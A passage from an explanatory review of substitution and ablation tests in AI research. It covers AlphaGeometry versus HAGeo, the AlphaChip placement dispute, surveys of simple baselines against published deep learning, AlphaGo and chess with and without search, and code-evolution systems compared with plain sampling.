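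The comparison between random points and HAGeo is much cleaner, because both use the same engine and the same number of attempts. With 2,048 attempts, HAGeo solves 59 more problems. With 8,192, random points solve 218, only 14 more than before, while HAGeo solves 287. So the choice of points matters a great deal, and HAGeo bases that choice on human knowledge of geometry. In the inventory's terms, human knowledge of the task has replaced learned weights.

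Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that the system solves all 30 problems, and 42 of a larger set of 50 that covers every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024. Its engine alone solves 16 of the 50. With one network and the original style of search, the system solved 27 after only 250 training steps. Adding a barely trained network therefore raised the total by 11, which fits the finding that even crude suggestions help a lot. Solving the other 15 took more training, several networks and a new search that let them share results, so that gain is not all due to learning either.

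The same goes for the improvement over the original AlphaGeometry, which solved 27 of the 50. Chervonyi and colleagues extended the formal language to cover 44 of the problems (88%) instead of 33 (66%), and the new system solved 42 of those 44. So at least 9 of the 15 extra problems it solved were problems the old system could not have attempted, however good its network was.

Learned systems have since done slightly better on the larger set. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes InternGeometry, an agent that solves 44 of the 50 problems after training on 13,000 examples, compared with about 300 million for AlphaGeometry2. Most of the problems it fails on need calculations that this type of engine can't express. Duan and colleagues tested HAGeo on other sets, so there is not yet a score from a simple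 substitute on the same problems.

HAGeo shows that 28 of the 30 problems can be solved without learning. The network still contributed to AlphaGeometry, whose engine solved 14 problems without it and 24 or 25 with it. Finding another way to supply good points does not change that contribution. Olympiad geometry at this level therefore did not require learning, but it is still reasonable to claim that the network produced much of AlphaGeometry's score.

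The distinction also matters for forecasts. HAGeo's rules about midpoints and circles are useless outside geometry, whereas Trinh and colleagues' training recipe could in principle produce a network for another branch of mathematics if someone wrote a new engine and generator. Ju and Dong (2026) warn in their review of the field, *AI for Mathematics*, that such systems may not transfer without substantial modification.

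### Random numbers in a tree search

Replacing the learned part inside the original system supports a stronger conclusion. In *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization*, Böther, Kißig and colleagues (2022) studied programs for the maximum independent set problem, which is to choose as many points of a graph as possible without choosing two that share a link. An example is picking the largest possible group of meetings with no clashes.

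An influential system from 2018 used a trained network to give every point a probability of belonging to the best set. A tree search then added points in order of probability until it reached a conflict, saved the partial solution, and repeated the process on what remained. The network produced 32 different sets of probabilities each time, and the search branched on these. The system also used two routines from KaMIS, a hand-written solver. One simplifies the graph before the search, and the other improves solutions through small local changes.

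Böther and colleagues rebuilt the system and replaced the network's probabilities with random values. The two right-hand columns show the average size of the sets the system found with the KaMIS routines switched on.

| Test set | Graphs | Solved by network without KaMIS routines | Network with routines | Random values with routines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATLIB | 500 | 2 | 426.25 | 426.48 |
| VC-BM | 40 | 40 | 44.35 | 44.58 |
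| DIMACS | 37 | 37 | 76.49 | 76.51 |
| PPI | 24 | 1 | 1,002.67 | 1,002.79 |

Random values did as well as the network on all four sets. Their tiny lead is not meaningful, because those runs also used an improved rule for choosing which partial solution to extend. The SATLIB results are the strongest evidence against the network. It had been trained on SATLIB graphs, but without the routines it found a valid solution for only 2 of 500 within the time limit. The 2018 paper had reported an average of 426 on this set. Böther and colleagues, who trained the network, could not reproduce that without the routines, even with the original code and weights.

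The network may have helped slightly when the KaMIS routines were off. In that setting, random values gave slightly smaller sets than the network on small graphs, although they did better than the network on graphs from Reddit. With the routines on, any benefit from the network disappeared. Since anybody using the system would keep the routines on, the credit for its results belongs to the engineered parts.

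The same test can also show that learning helps. Böther and colleagues applied it to *Learning What to Defer*, a 2020 system that trains its network by reinforcement learning. Replacing the network's output with random values made the solutions noticeably worse. The trained version was also fast, averaging 4 seconds on the DIMACS graphs compared with 121 for KaMIS. However, they ran this system without the KaMIS routines, which had hidden any effect of the network in the other system. The test would be worth repeating with those routines switched on.

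### Google's chip placement method

Researchers have had a long and bitter dispute over what counts as a fair substitute in chip design. A chip contains large blocks called macros, such as memory arrays, and their positions affect its speed, power use and size. Google's method, now called AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning to train a network that places macros one at a time on a grid. A conventional algorithm then arranges the smaller components, and a formula scores the layout for wire length, density and congestion. This score is called the proxy cost because it stands in for measurements that engineers can make only later in the design process.

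Google's researchers ran a substitution test from the beginning. In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), they replaced the learning method with simulated annealing and kept the same inputs and cost function. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements, but it also accepts some changes for the worse, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck. The 2021 *Nature* version of the work reported that the learning method got better results than annealing and produced layouts at least as good as human designers'.

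Critics argued that the annealing had been too weak. A second group at Google wrote a study in 2022 claiming that a properly implemented version beat the network, and an outside group published a critical assessment in 2023 based on tests with public chip designs. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied for the original team in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They report that an internal committee found that the 2022 study's experiments did not support its conclusions. Their main objection to the outside group is that it did not test their method, because it left out pre-training, in which the network learns from other chip designs. They compare this to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game.

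The outside group has since repeated its experiments. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which they have revised to cover events up to November 2025, respond to the technical objections one by one:

| Google's objection | Change in the new tests |
|---|---|
| No pre-training | Started from the pre-trained network that Google released in August 2024 |
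| 26 processes collecting experience instead of 512 | 256 processes, with longer runs to compensate |
| 8 GPUs instead of 16 | Still 8, as in Google's own published instructions |
| Training stopped too early | 400 iterations instead of the suggested 200, with extra attempts on large designs |
| Outdated 45 and 12 nanometre designs | Added 7 nanometre designs |

They also improved the annealing, which now achieves up to 26% better proxy cost than their earlier version in the same time, with a quarter of the computing resources. This large gain shows how much a comparison can depend on how well the baseline is tuned. In the new tests, annealing and human designers still did better than AlphaChip, and annealing used far less computation.

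The value of pre-training is harder to settle. Goldie and colleagues say that on one public processor design, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the result a pre-trained one produced in 6. Cheng and colleagues point out that Google wrote in its code repository in 2022 that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than the published ones. Both statements can be true if pre-training mainly saves time. Cheng and colleagues also tried Google's instructions for pre-training, and still list the method's benefits and its ability to handle larger designs as open questions.

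The two sides also disagree about commercial software. Cheng and colleagues include a placement tool from the company Cadence among their baselines. Goldie and colleagues object to comparisons with proprietary programs that were released after their work and might have borrowed from it. They report that in a blind test inside Google in 2020, their method beat one leading commercial tool by 13 to 4 with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1 with 4 ties. The tools' licences forbid them to publish the comparison, so outsiders can't check how well Google had set up the tools. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Goldie and colleagues are defending their own method and Kahng was also the senior author of RePlAce, one of the programs that the *Nature* paper claimed to beat.

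On the public designs, the evidence now favours the critics. A well-tuned substitute does at least as well as the network there, so learning was not needed. The evidence is much less clear for Google's own chips, where Google trained the network on 20 blocks before testing it. Google used 10, 15 and then 25 of the network's layouts in three successive generations of its AI chips, which is good evidence that the method works in production. *Nature* also investigated the paper and, in 2024, upheld it with an addendum. But in its published case for those production layouts, Google compares them with the work of human experts, not with the improved annealing. Only Google has the designs needed to run that annealing on the same blocks, which would settle much of the argument.

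## How often simple baselines match published deep learning

Olympiad geometry and chip placement are individual cases, and researchers often re-test a method because they already suspect its baseline was weak. To estimate how often a simple baseline would match a published result, they have to choose the papers before seeing how the baselines perform.

In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared simple baselines with deep learning methods from 36 papers published in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals between January 2024 and September 2026. Each method uses a neural network with many layers to make a scientific prediction, such as how strongly a drug binds to a protein. The researchers chose one task per paper and had a language model, Claude Opus 5, write a simpler predictor for it. These baselines recovered a median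 of 95.5% and a mean of 85.7% of the gap between the score of a trivial guess and the published score. On 12 of the 36 tasks, the baseline matched or beat the published method.

These baselines had little computing power. Claude made five attempts at each task, writing one script per attempt. Each script could run for up to 30 minutes on four CPU cores, with no internet access or pretrained weights. A task's result is the median of the attempts that worked. Of the 180 scripts, 23 crashed before writing any predictions. Counting those as zeros lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged.

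### What the 95.5% measures

Ellington and colleagues call their measure simple baseline strength:

strength = (baseline score − trivial score) / (deep learning score − trivial score)

The trivial score comes from a constant guess, such as the average of the training data, or from a fixed rule. A strength of 0 means the baseline is no better than the trivial guess, and a strength of 1 means it matches the published method. The formula also works for error metrics, where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator change sign together.

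A network in one of the papers was trained to estimate finger forces from electrodes in the muscles. The trivial guess had an error of 5.59, and the network 1.95. The baseline's strength, meaning its improvement over the trivial guess divided by the network's improvement, was 1.01, which corresponds to an error of about 1.91.

That baseline depended heavily on how the task was set up. The instructions asked for a separate predictor for each person and each direction of movement. In a later experiment, Claude got the text of the paper instead of those instructions, and the baseline's strength fell to 0.15. In an inventory of the system, splitting the problem this way would count as human knowledge of the task, and it probably mattered more here than choosing between a deep network and a simple method.

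A baseline can also have a high strength while making much larger errors than the published method. Another task was to predict the energy needed to break clusters of metal atoms apart. The trivial guess was off by about 913 units and the published method by 41. A baseline with twice the published error would still have a strength of 95%, close to the study's median of 95.5%. The count of 12 wins and ties out of 36 is therefore easier to interpret than the median strength.

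On six tasks, Claude's baselines recovered less than half of the gap. Three involved the energies of molecules, including molecules attached to catalysts. The others involved DNA strands binding to each other, how mutations change a gene's activity, and where in the cell a protein ends up. In all six, the input was a raw sequence, a structure written as text, or a list of atomic positions. A simple method can't do much with such data until somebody works out useful features, whereas a deep network can learn them, so deep learning may have been worth using here. But the baselines did about as well as the published methods on several other tasks with the same kinds of input. At least one script also crashed on each of the six tasks, and two of the results come from only two working attempts each.

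### Re-tests within single fields

Other researchers have re-tested deep learning methods one field at a time. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) re-ran programs that suggest films or products, in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) re-tested metric learning, which trains a network to place images of similar things close together, in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined networks that solve the equations of fluid flow, in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested predictions of how a cell responds when an experimenter turns a gene up or down, in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. Ellington and colleagues also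 cite re-tests by Zeng and colleagues (2023) on time-series forecasting and by Grinsztajn and colleagues (2022) on tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns like a spreadsheet.

| Field and study | Sample | Selection rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical and life sciences, Ellington and colleagues | 36 papers, 2024 to 2026 | Leading journals, open access, public data | Baselines matched or beat 12 |
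| Recommendation, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | 12 papers, 2015 to 2018 | New neural methods at six conferences, with working code (12 of 26) | Baselines could beat 11 |
| Metric learning, Musgrave and colleagues | 14 methods, 2006 to 2019 | Mainly methods from recent conferences | Newer methods about level with those of 2006 |
| Fluid equations, McGreivy and Hakim | 76 papers, 2016 to 2023 | Every paper they found that claimed to beat a standard solver | 60 used weak baselines; better solvers won 7 of 10 re-runs |
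| Gene perturbation, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues | 7 deep models, 4 datasets | Datasets used by the papers that introduced three of the models | No model consistently beat the baselines |
| Time series, Zeng and colleagues | 9 datasets | Long-term forecasting | One-layer linear models beat the Transformer networks tested |
| Tabular data, Grinsztajn and colleagues | 45 datasets | Result is for medium-sized datasets | Methods based on decision trees beat the neural networks tested |

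The five rows on work from before 2025 are good evidence that weak baselines were common in those fields at the time, but they don't measure how current methods would perform.

The recommendation result held up in a larger sample. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) could reproduce seven neural methods in the first version of their study, *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, and simple methods often beat six of them. In the larger version, simple, long-known methods such as nearest neighbours, which recommends what people with similar tastes liked, beat 8 of 12. Adding older linear models raised the count to 11. The remaining method was clearly better than the baselines on only one dataset.

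Research on metric learning focuses mostly on improving the loss, the formula that training minimises. Musgrave and colleagues retrained 14 methods with the same network and tuning procedure. Published comparisons often showed new losses doubling the accuracy of those from 2006, but many papers had copied the older figures from a badly configured version instead of running the 2006 losses themselves. One widely cited 2017 paper also used a stronger network than its rivals, so much of its gain probably came from the network. *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms* (2019), an earlier re-test of 12 algorithms, also found that some new methods did significantly worse under equal conditions.

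In fluid dynamics, two kinds of unfair comparison were common. Some papers timed a rough network against a very precise solver, even though the solver would have run faster at lower accuracy. Others chose a slow solver when much faster ones existed. McGreivy and Hakim re-ran ten results with better solvers. One claimed thousandfold speed-up shrank to sevenfold, and in another paper that claimed the same speed-up, the network was ten times slower than the solver. Papers with strong baselines also tended to report smaller gains, so a very large gain is a reason to check the baseline.

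Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly (2026), in *Can AI be Easy?*, tested an 80-line learning program on 124 tables of mostly software engineering data, where the aim is to find good settings while checking few of them. With fewer than 100 checked examples, the program got 85% to 95% of the way to the best known result. They don't expect this to carry over to vision, speech or text generation.

### Gene perturbation since 2025

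Gene perturbation has had much more follow-up work than the other fields. In the original test, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked seven deep models to predict what happens when an experimenter turns up two genes at once. The baseline added together the effects measured for each gene alone, and every deep model had a substantially larger error. For single genes that the models had not seen perturbed, none was consistently better than predicting the average response to all the other perturbations. The researchers had asked the models' developers to review the code for the test, which makes a badly run comparison less likely.

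Several later studies had similar results. *Systema* found that two plain averages did about as well as three established deep methods across ten datasets. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on six datasets. The best overall was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, with inputs from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do. A random forest using gene descriptions learned by a deep model called scFoundation came second. Deep learning therefore supplied useful inputs, but the existing catalogue worked slightly better.

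Whether a simple baseline matches a deep model depends heavily on the metric. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* notes that many perturbations hardly change the cell, so a model can appear accurate by describing an ordinary cell. Panagopoulos and colleagues found that changing the number of genes in one metric changed the winner in 86.7% of their comparisons. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, reports that deep models do better on some newer metrics and concludes that "the jury is still out".

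This field also has the clearest case of deep learning outperforming strong baselines, at least on one task. *OCCAM* (2026) presents a deep model that predicts the effects of perturbations in different cell lines (populations of cells grown in the laboratory). One of its four simple baselines assumes that a perturbation will have the same effect in one cell line as was measured in others. When the model had trained on a cell line but not on the tested perturbation in that line, its predicted changes had a correlation of 0.40 with the measured ones, compared with 0.23 for this baseline.

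The model's results were weaker on cell lines it had not trained on. It was still the best of nine methods at telling the effects of different perturbations apart, but the copying baseline's predictions correlated better with the measured changes. On one of these cell lines, all five deep models had errors more than ten times as large as those from predicting no change. These results also come from the developers' own tests. The model appears to have learned something useful about how perturbations differ, but it does not reliably predict gene activity in a new kind of cell.

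### A new method or learning itself

Most of these baselines are trained on data. Of the 157 scripts that produced a score for Ellington and colleagues, 85 used gradient-boosted trees, in which each small decision tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, appeared in 47. Claude was instructed only to produce a reasonable baseline, and limits on time and hardware kept the baselines simple. When such a baseline matches a published method, it shows that the new method was unnecessary for that score, but not that people could have reached the score without machine learning.

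In the metric learning results, training on the task raised accuracy much more than newer loss functions did. On a standard set of bird photographs, a network with only general training in image recognition matched a photograph to one of the same species 51.1% of the time. Further training with a loss from 2006 raised this to 68.1%, and none of the 12 newer methods did better. On photographs of cars, the further training raised accuracy from 46.9% to 81.8%, and the best newer method reached 85.5%. Training on the task therefore added 17 points for birds and 35 for cars, while 13 years of work on the loss added nothing for birds and about 4 points for cars. The newer methods' failure to improve much on the 2006 loss does not show that learning contributed little.

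Another experiment by Ellington and colleagues comes closer to testing learning itself. On eight tasks, they gave Claude the paper's abstract and the cases to predict, but no training examples, so it had to write rules from what it already knew. The median strength was 0.17, compared with 0.86 when Claude had the same abstract and all the training data. This is good evidence that most of the predictive power on those tasks came from the data. The test is imperfect because experts who spent years on one task might write much better rules, and Claude's own knowledge also came from training.

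The fluid dynamics re-runs do test whether learning was needed, because people wrote the standard solvers by hand. Those solvers won 7 times out of 10. The sum that beat the deep models on pairs of genes is a less clear case. It has no trained weights, but it replaces training with arithmetic on laboratory measurements of each gene. Nearest neighbours in recommendation also fits no weights, but it depends entirely on records of what people chose.

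| What the baseline does | Example | What follows if it matches the deep method |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a simpler model | Gradient-boosted trees | The new method was unnecessary for this score |
| Does fixed calculations on data | Adding the effects of two genes | Training was unnecessary, but the data may not have been |
| Follows hand-written rules | A standard fluid solver | Learning was unnecessary for this score |

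### Why the true rate could be higher or lower

The 36 papers were not a random sample, and even if they had been, 12 out of 36 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 50%. Several features of these studies could make deep learning look worse than it is. Researchers are more likely to survey a field when they have doubts about it. Ellington and colleagues included only tasks with a clear right answer and a manageable amount of public data, which excludes generating text or designing proteins. The task documents given to Claude also included the published score in at least 23 cases, and Claude may have seen the papers in training. Knowing the target score doesn't reveal the answers, but it could affect when a programmer stops trying for something better.

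Other features may lead these studies to understate how often simple baselines match deep learning. Claude had one try per script, and on nine tasks, letting it revise its work for five hours raised the mean strength from 0.88 to 0.96. That difference was not statistically significant, and Claude could read the published scores in most of the longer runs but not in the short ones. In recommendation, 14 of the 26 papers were left out of the comparison because the researchers could not reproduce their set-up. Papers without usable code or data may well have weaker results than papers that provide both.

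Unreported negative results also make deep learning look better. McGreivy and Hakim compared their 76 papers with 60 others that used a type of network known to be slower than standard solvers. The abstract mentioned speed or the amount of computation in 80% of the papers that claimed a win, but in only 8% of the others. If researchers don't report when a network loses, a survey of published wins will underestimate how often networks lose.

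It is hard to say which of these effects is larger. A reasonable starting guess is that a simple trained baseline would match one in three recent deep learning methods in leading science journals. In fields where re-tests have already exposed weak baselines, the guess should be well over half, unless the paper includes the baselines that beat its predecessors. The chance that no learning was needed is presumably much lower in most fields, but only the fluid dynamics re-runs measure it directly, and those ten papers were mostly chosen because they were highly cited.

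None of these guesses applies to announcements from frontier AI companies, because the studies all sampled research papers, methods or datasets. A similar survey of announcements would also need a different measure. Comparing a model with a simple baseline assumes a fixed set of training data that both can use, but a frontier model learns from a vast private collection and then attempts many kinds of task. Simple methods such as gradient-boosted trees can't repair a codebase, so the useful baselines for a coding agent would be an older model in the same harness and the new model in a plain one. Outsiders can often run the second baseline, but they can run the first only if the company still offers the older model and has released the harness.

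## Removing search or the pipeline around a model

Running a new model in a plain harness is the opposite of the substitution test. The experimenter keeps the learned part, removes the search or software around it, and measures how much performance drops. Board games suit this test well because a game-playing network can choose a move on its own, and game results show which version is stronger.

### Go with and without tree search

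AlphaGo Zero's network takes a Go position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimated chance of winning. The simplest way to play is to take the most probable move. The full program instead runs a tree search. Each simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, favouring moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far, or that earlier simulations rarely tried. The network evaluates the new position, and the program updates the average evaluation of each move that led there. After many simulations, the program is most likely to play the move it has visited most.

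Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated both versions in a tournament with 5 seconds per move. They used the Elo scale, on which the gap d between two players predicts the stronger one's expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A gap of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, and a gap of 400 about 91%.

| Program | Uses search | Elo |
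|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, similar but with human games and features | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | 3,055 |

Removing search lowers AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating by 2,130 points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about five games in a million against the full program. The network is still a strong player without search. It is rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which had search and 176 graphics processors, and should win about 37% of games against it.

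Only the gap between the two Elo ratings is meaningful, because the Elo scale has no natural zero. Dividing 3,055 by 5,185 would credit the network with 59% of the program's strength, but adding 1,000 points to every program's rating would raise that share to 66% without changing any of the predictions.

The network's own 3,055 points also depend on search. During training, a tree search chose every move of the practice games, with 1,600 simulations per move in the first training run. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves that the search rated highest and the eventual winner. DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as its own teacher, but more exactly, the network learned from the combination of itself and search. Turning off search at playing time doesn't remove what the network learned this way.

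The learned network's performance also depends on human design. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same games and ran each with AlphaGo Zero's search. Using a residual network, in which layers can pass their input forward unchanged, added more than 600 Elo points. Combining the separate networks for moves and evaluation into one added about 600 more. People chose both designs, but an experiment that removes only the search would include these gains in the learned network's contribution.

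### Chess without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) ran the same test on two chess programs, AlphaZero and its open-source relative Leela Chess Zero. The search used 400 simulations per move.

| Program | Most probable move | Best evaluation | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

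Removing search lowers these programs' ratings by between 440 and 693 points. The drop is far larger in Go, but that doesn't show that search matters less in chess, because the Go program probably ran many more simulations and the two sets of ratings come from different tournaments. "Without search" is a slightly loose description of the middle column, since a program has to evaluate the position after each legal move to find the best one, which is a search one move deep.

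Ruoss and colleagues then trained chess models to play without search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess engines, estimate the winning chances after every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion labelled examples and would have taken about 24 years without parallel computing. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, learned to predict Stockfish's estimates. To play, it rates every legal move and picks the one with the highest rating.

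The largest version reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs, its rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because humans resign lost positions while programs play on, because the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. The transformer also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with search. Memorization can't explain the puzzle result, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

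This is grandmaster-level chess with almost no search during play, but it does not show what learning can do without search, because every training label came from a Stockfish search. The weights hold an approximation of those search results. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the Leela team, likewise describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) also took its labels from Stockfish, using version 17.

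Stockfish 16 evaluates positions with a small, fast network whose training data came from an earlier Stockfish that used human chess heuristics. Stockfish 16 then searches with this network to produce the labels that trained the transformer, so human knowledge reached the transformer through the labels. An inventory should list the source of the labels separately, as with the proofs that trained AlphaGeometry.

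The Lichess player even used some search directly. In completely won positions, the transformer sometimes gave several moves the top rating and switched between plans without finishing the game. If the transformer's five best moves all had winning chances above 99%, the program checked them with Stockfish and played Stockfish's choice.

### A learned evaluation in Stockfish, and poker without deep learning

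Stockfish's developers had made the reverse change in 2020, keeping the search and adding a learned evaluation to the hand-written one. In their test games, the new version gained roughly 90 Elo points, which means an expected score of about 63% against the old version. That is a large gain at the top of computer chess, where most games are draws. But it measures only how much better the network was than a very good hand-written evaluation, not everything that evaluating positions contributes to Stockfish.

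The poker programs Libratus and Pluribus used no deep learning. Libratus beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at the six-player game in 2019. Each program first computed a general strategy by playing against itself, using a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. After a hand, the method works out how much better each alternative action would have done and makes the better ones more likely next time. During real games, each program used search to refine this strategy for the current situation.

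These programs are good evidence that superhuman play doesn't require a deep network, but not that it can be achieved without learning, because their general strategy came from experience. A table of probabilities built by self-play meets the definition of a learned component, as do the weights of a network.

### Exchanging training for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and try to connect opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. On the 9×9 board, he then varied the number of positions searched during play from 1 to 512.

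For every tenfold increase in training compute, a program needed about 15 times less compute at playing time to reach the same rating. This continued until the search had shrunk to a single position, leaving the network to play alone. In symbols, with T for training compute and S for compute at playing time, programs of equal strength roughly satisfy

S ∝ T^(−1.18)

because 10^1.18 is about 15. With 100 times the training, a program needs only about 1/225 of the compute at playing time.

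How much of a program's strength comes from search depends on how its developer divided compute between training and search, as well as on what the game requires. Suppose two Hex programs have the same rating, but one was lightly trained and uses a large search, while the other was heavily trained and uses almost none. Removing search would make the first much weaker but barely affect the second.

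Training and search also overlap in this exchange. Jones trained every network with a 64-position search, as AlphaZero does, so more training also meant more searching. The measured rate applies to a small board on which the best programs already played perfectly. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found similar growth in strength with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. That supports the link between training and strength, but it doesn't provide an exchange rate between training and search for those games, let alone for language models.

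### Language models that rewrite programs

In code evolution, the search is over programs instead of moves. A language model rewrites existing programs, an automatic scorer runs the new versions, and selection rules determine which ones the model rewrites next. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve drew attention to the method in 2025 by improving several mathematical bounds. One problem was to place 26 circles in a unit square without overlaps and maximize the sum of their radii. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 2.634 to 2.63586.

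ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the company Sakana AI, slightly beat that with only 150 programs. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes quite an elaborate pipeline. It keeps several separate populations of programs and favours parents that score well but have few offspring. It rejects new programs that are nearly copies of old ones, shifts work towards whichever language model has been producing improvements, and regularly summarises what has worked for use in later prompts.

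Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, took nearly all of this away. They tested two baselines:

- Independent sampling gives the model the same prompt up to 2,000 times and keeps the best program.
- Sequential sampling generates 20 programs, then shows the model three randomly chosen ones that ran successfully, with their scores, each time it writes a program for the next batch. After ten batches it starts again from scratch.

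Neither baseline favours high-scoring programs as parents, and both select by score only at the end. All three systems used Google's Gemini 2.5 models, the same minimal prompts and up to $20 in model fees per problem. The nine problems came from AlphaEvolve's original set. In the table, an arrow shows whether higher or lower is better.

| Problem | Independent | Sequential | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
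|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.522 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap ↓ | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3810 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance ↓ | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
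| Heilbronn triangles ↑ | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions ↑ | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |
| Circle packing ↑ | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on 6 of the 9 problems, and independent sampling did so on 4, with two ties each. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so a few of the close results might change with another run. A poor set-up is a less likely explanation for ShinkaEvolve's results, because its lead developer helped with the runs, Gideoni did part of the work as an intern at Sakana AI, and the researchers tuned some settings when the defaults were uncompetitive.

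The table provides much less evidence about AlphaEvolve, which probably had a larger budget and more expert guidance. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. The record before AlphaEvolve was 592, and none of the three cheaper systems came close to it. Something in AlphaEvolve's set-up made a large difference, but it could have been the pipeline, the budget or its users' guidance.

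### The human who frames the problem

Changing the problem's formulation helped more than changing the search. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of frequencies. The problem is to find how small the regions where they are negative can be if both are negative only near zero. Any suitable function gives a bound on the answer. Mathematicians had reached a bound of 0.3523 with functions built from four polynomial terms, and AlphaEvolve reached 0.3521 by searching over the same four terms.

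Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight terms and rescaled the polynomials to keep the arithmetic accurate. With the same $20 budget, all three systems, simple and elaborate alike, then reached 0.3482. This human change improved the result more than ten times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had. Limiting the circles to a radius of 0.1 made the results worse, and all three systems stopped at 2.514.

ShinkaEvolve's standard circle-packing prompt also contains expert hints. It suggests varying the circle sizes, placing some circles at corners and edges, and using particular optimisation routines. ShinkaEvolve found its best-known packing in 3 out of 3 runs with these hints and 1 out of 3 with a minimal prompt. With only three runs per prompt, chance could easily produce that difference. Even so, any account of how ShinkaEvolve found the packing so quickly should include the hints.

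The same prompt lowered the scores of both baselines, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.63590 to 2.621 for sequential sampling, so the value of a hint depends on the system that receives it. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints were written to correct mistakes ShinkaEvolve tends to make, which would do little for a method that makes other mistakes. In an earlier version of their work, independent sampling did find the best-known packing when its prompt included an exact routine for computing the radii.

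People do similar work for AlphaEvolve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that best guided it towards valid solutions. Readers can easily miss this work when a paper presents the finished problem statement and the new record.

### Noisy tests and poor harnesses

Code evolution can also design harnesses. Lange and colleagues had ShinkaEvolve write harnesses that used up to ten calls to GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They reported that the best harness outperformed hand-designed ones, including majority voting, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer.

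Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve's harness with those found by independent sampling and by ADAS, an older system. Each search's harness was selected by running candidates three times on the 30 questions from 2024. On the 2025 questions, accuracy fell by more than 10% for all three harnesses but by only about 5% for majority voting, which was more accurate than all three. With ten runs per question, the harnesses from ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling were equally accurate.

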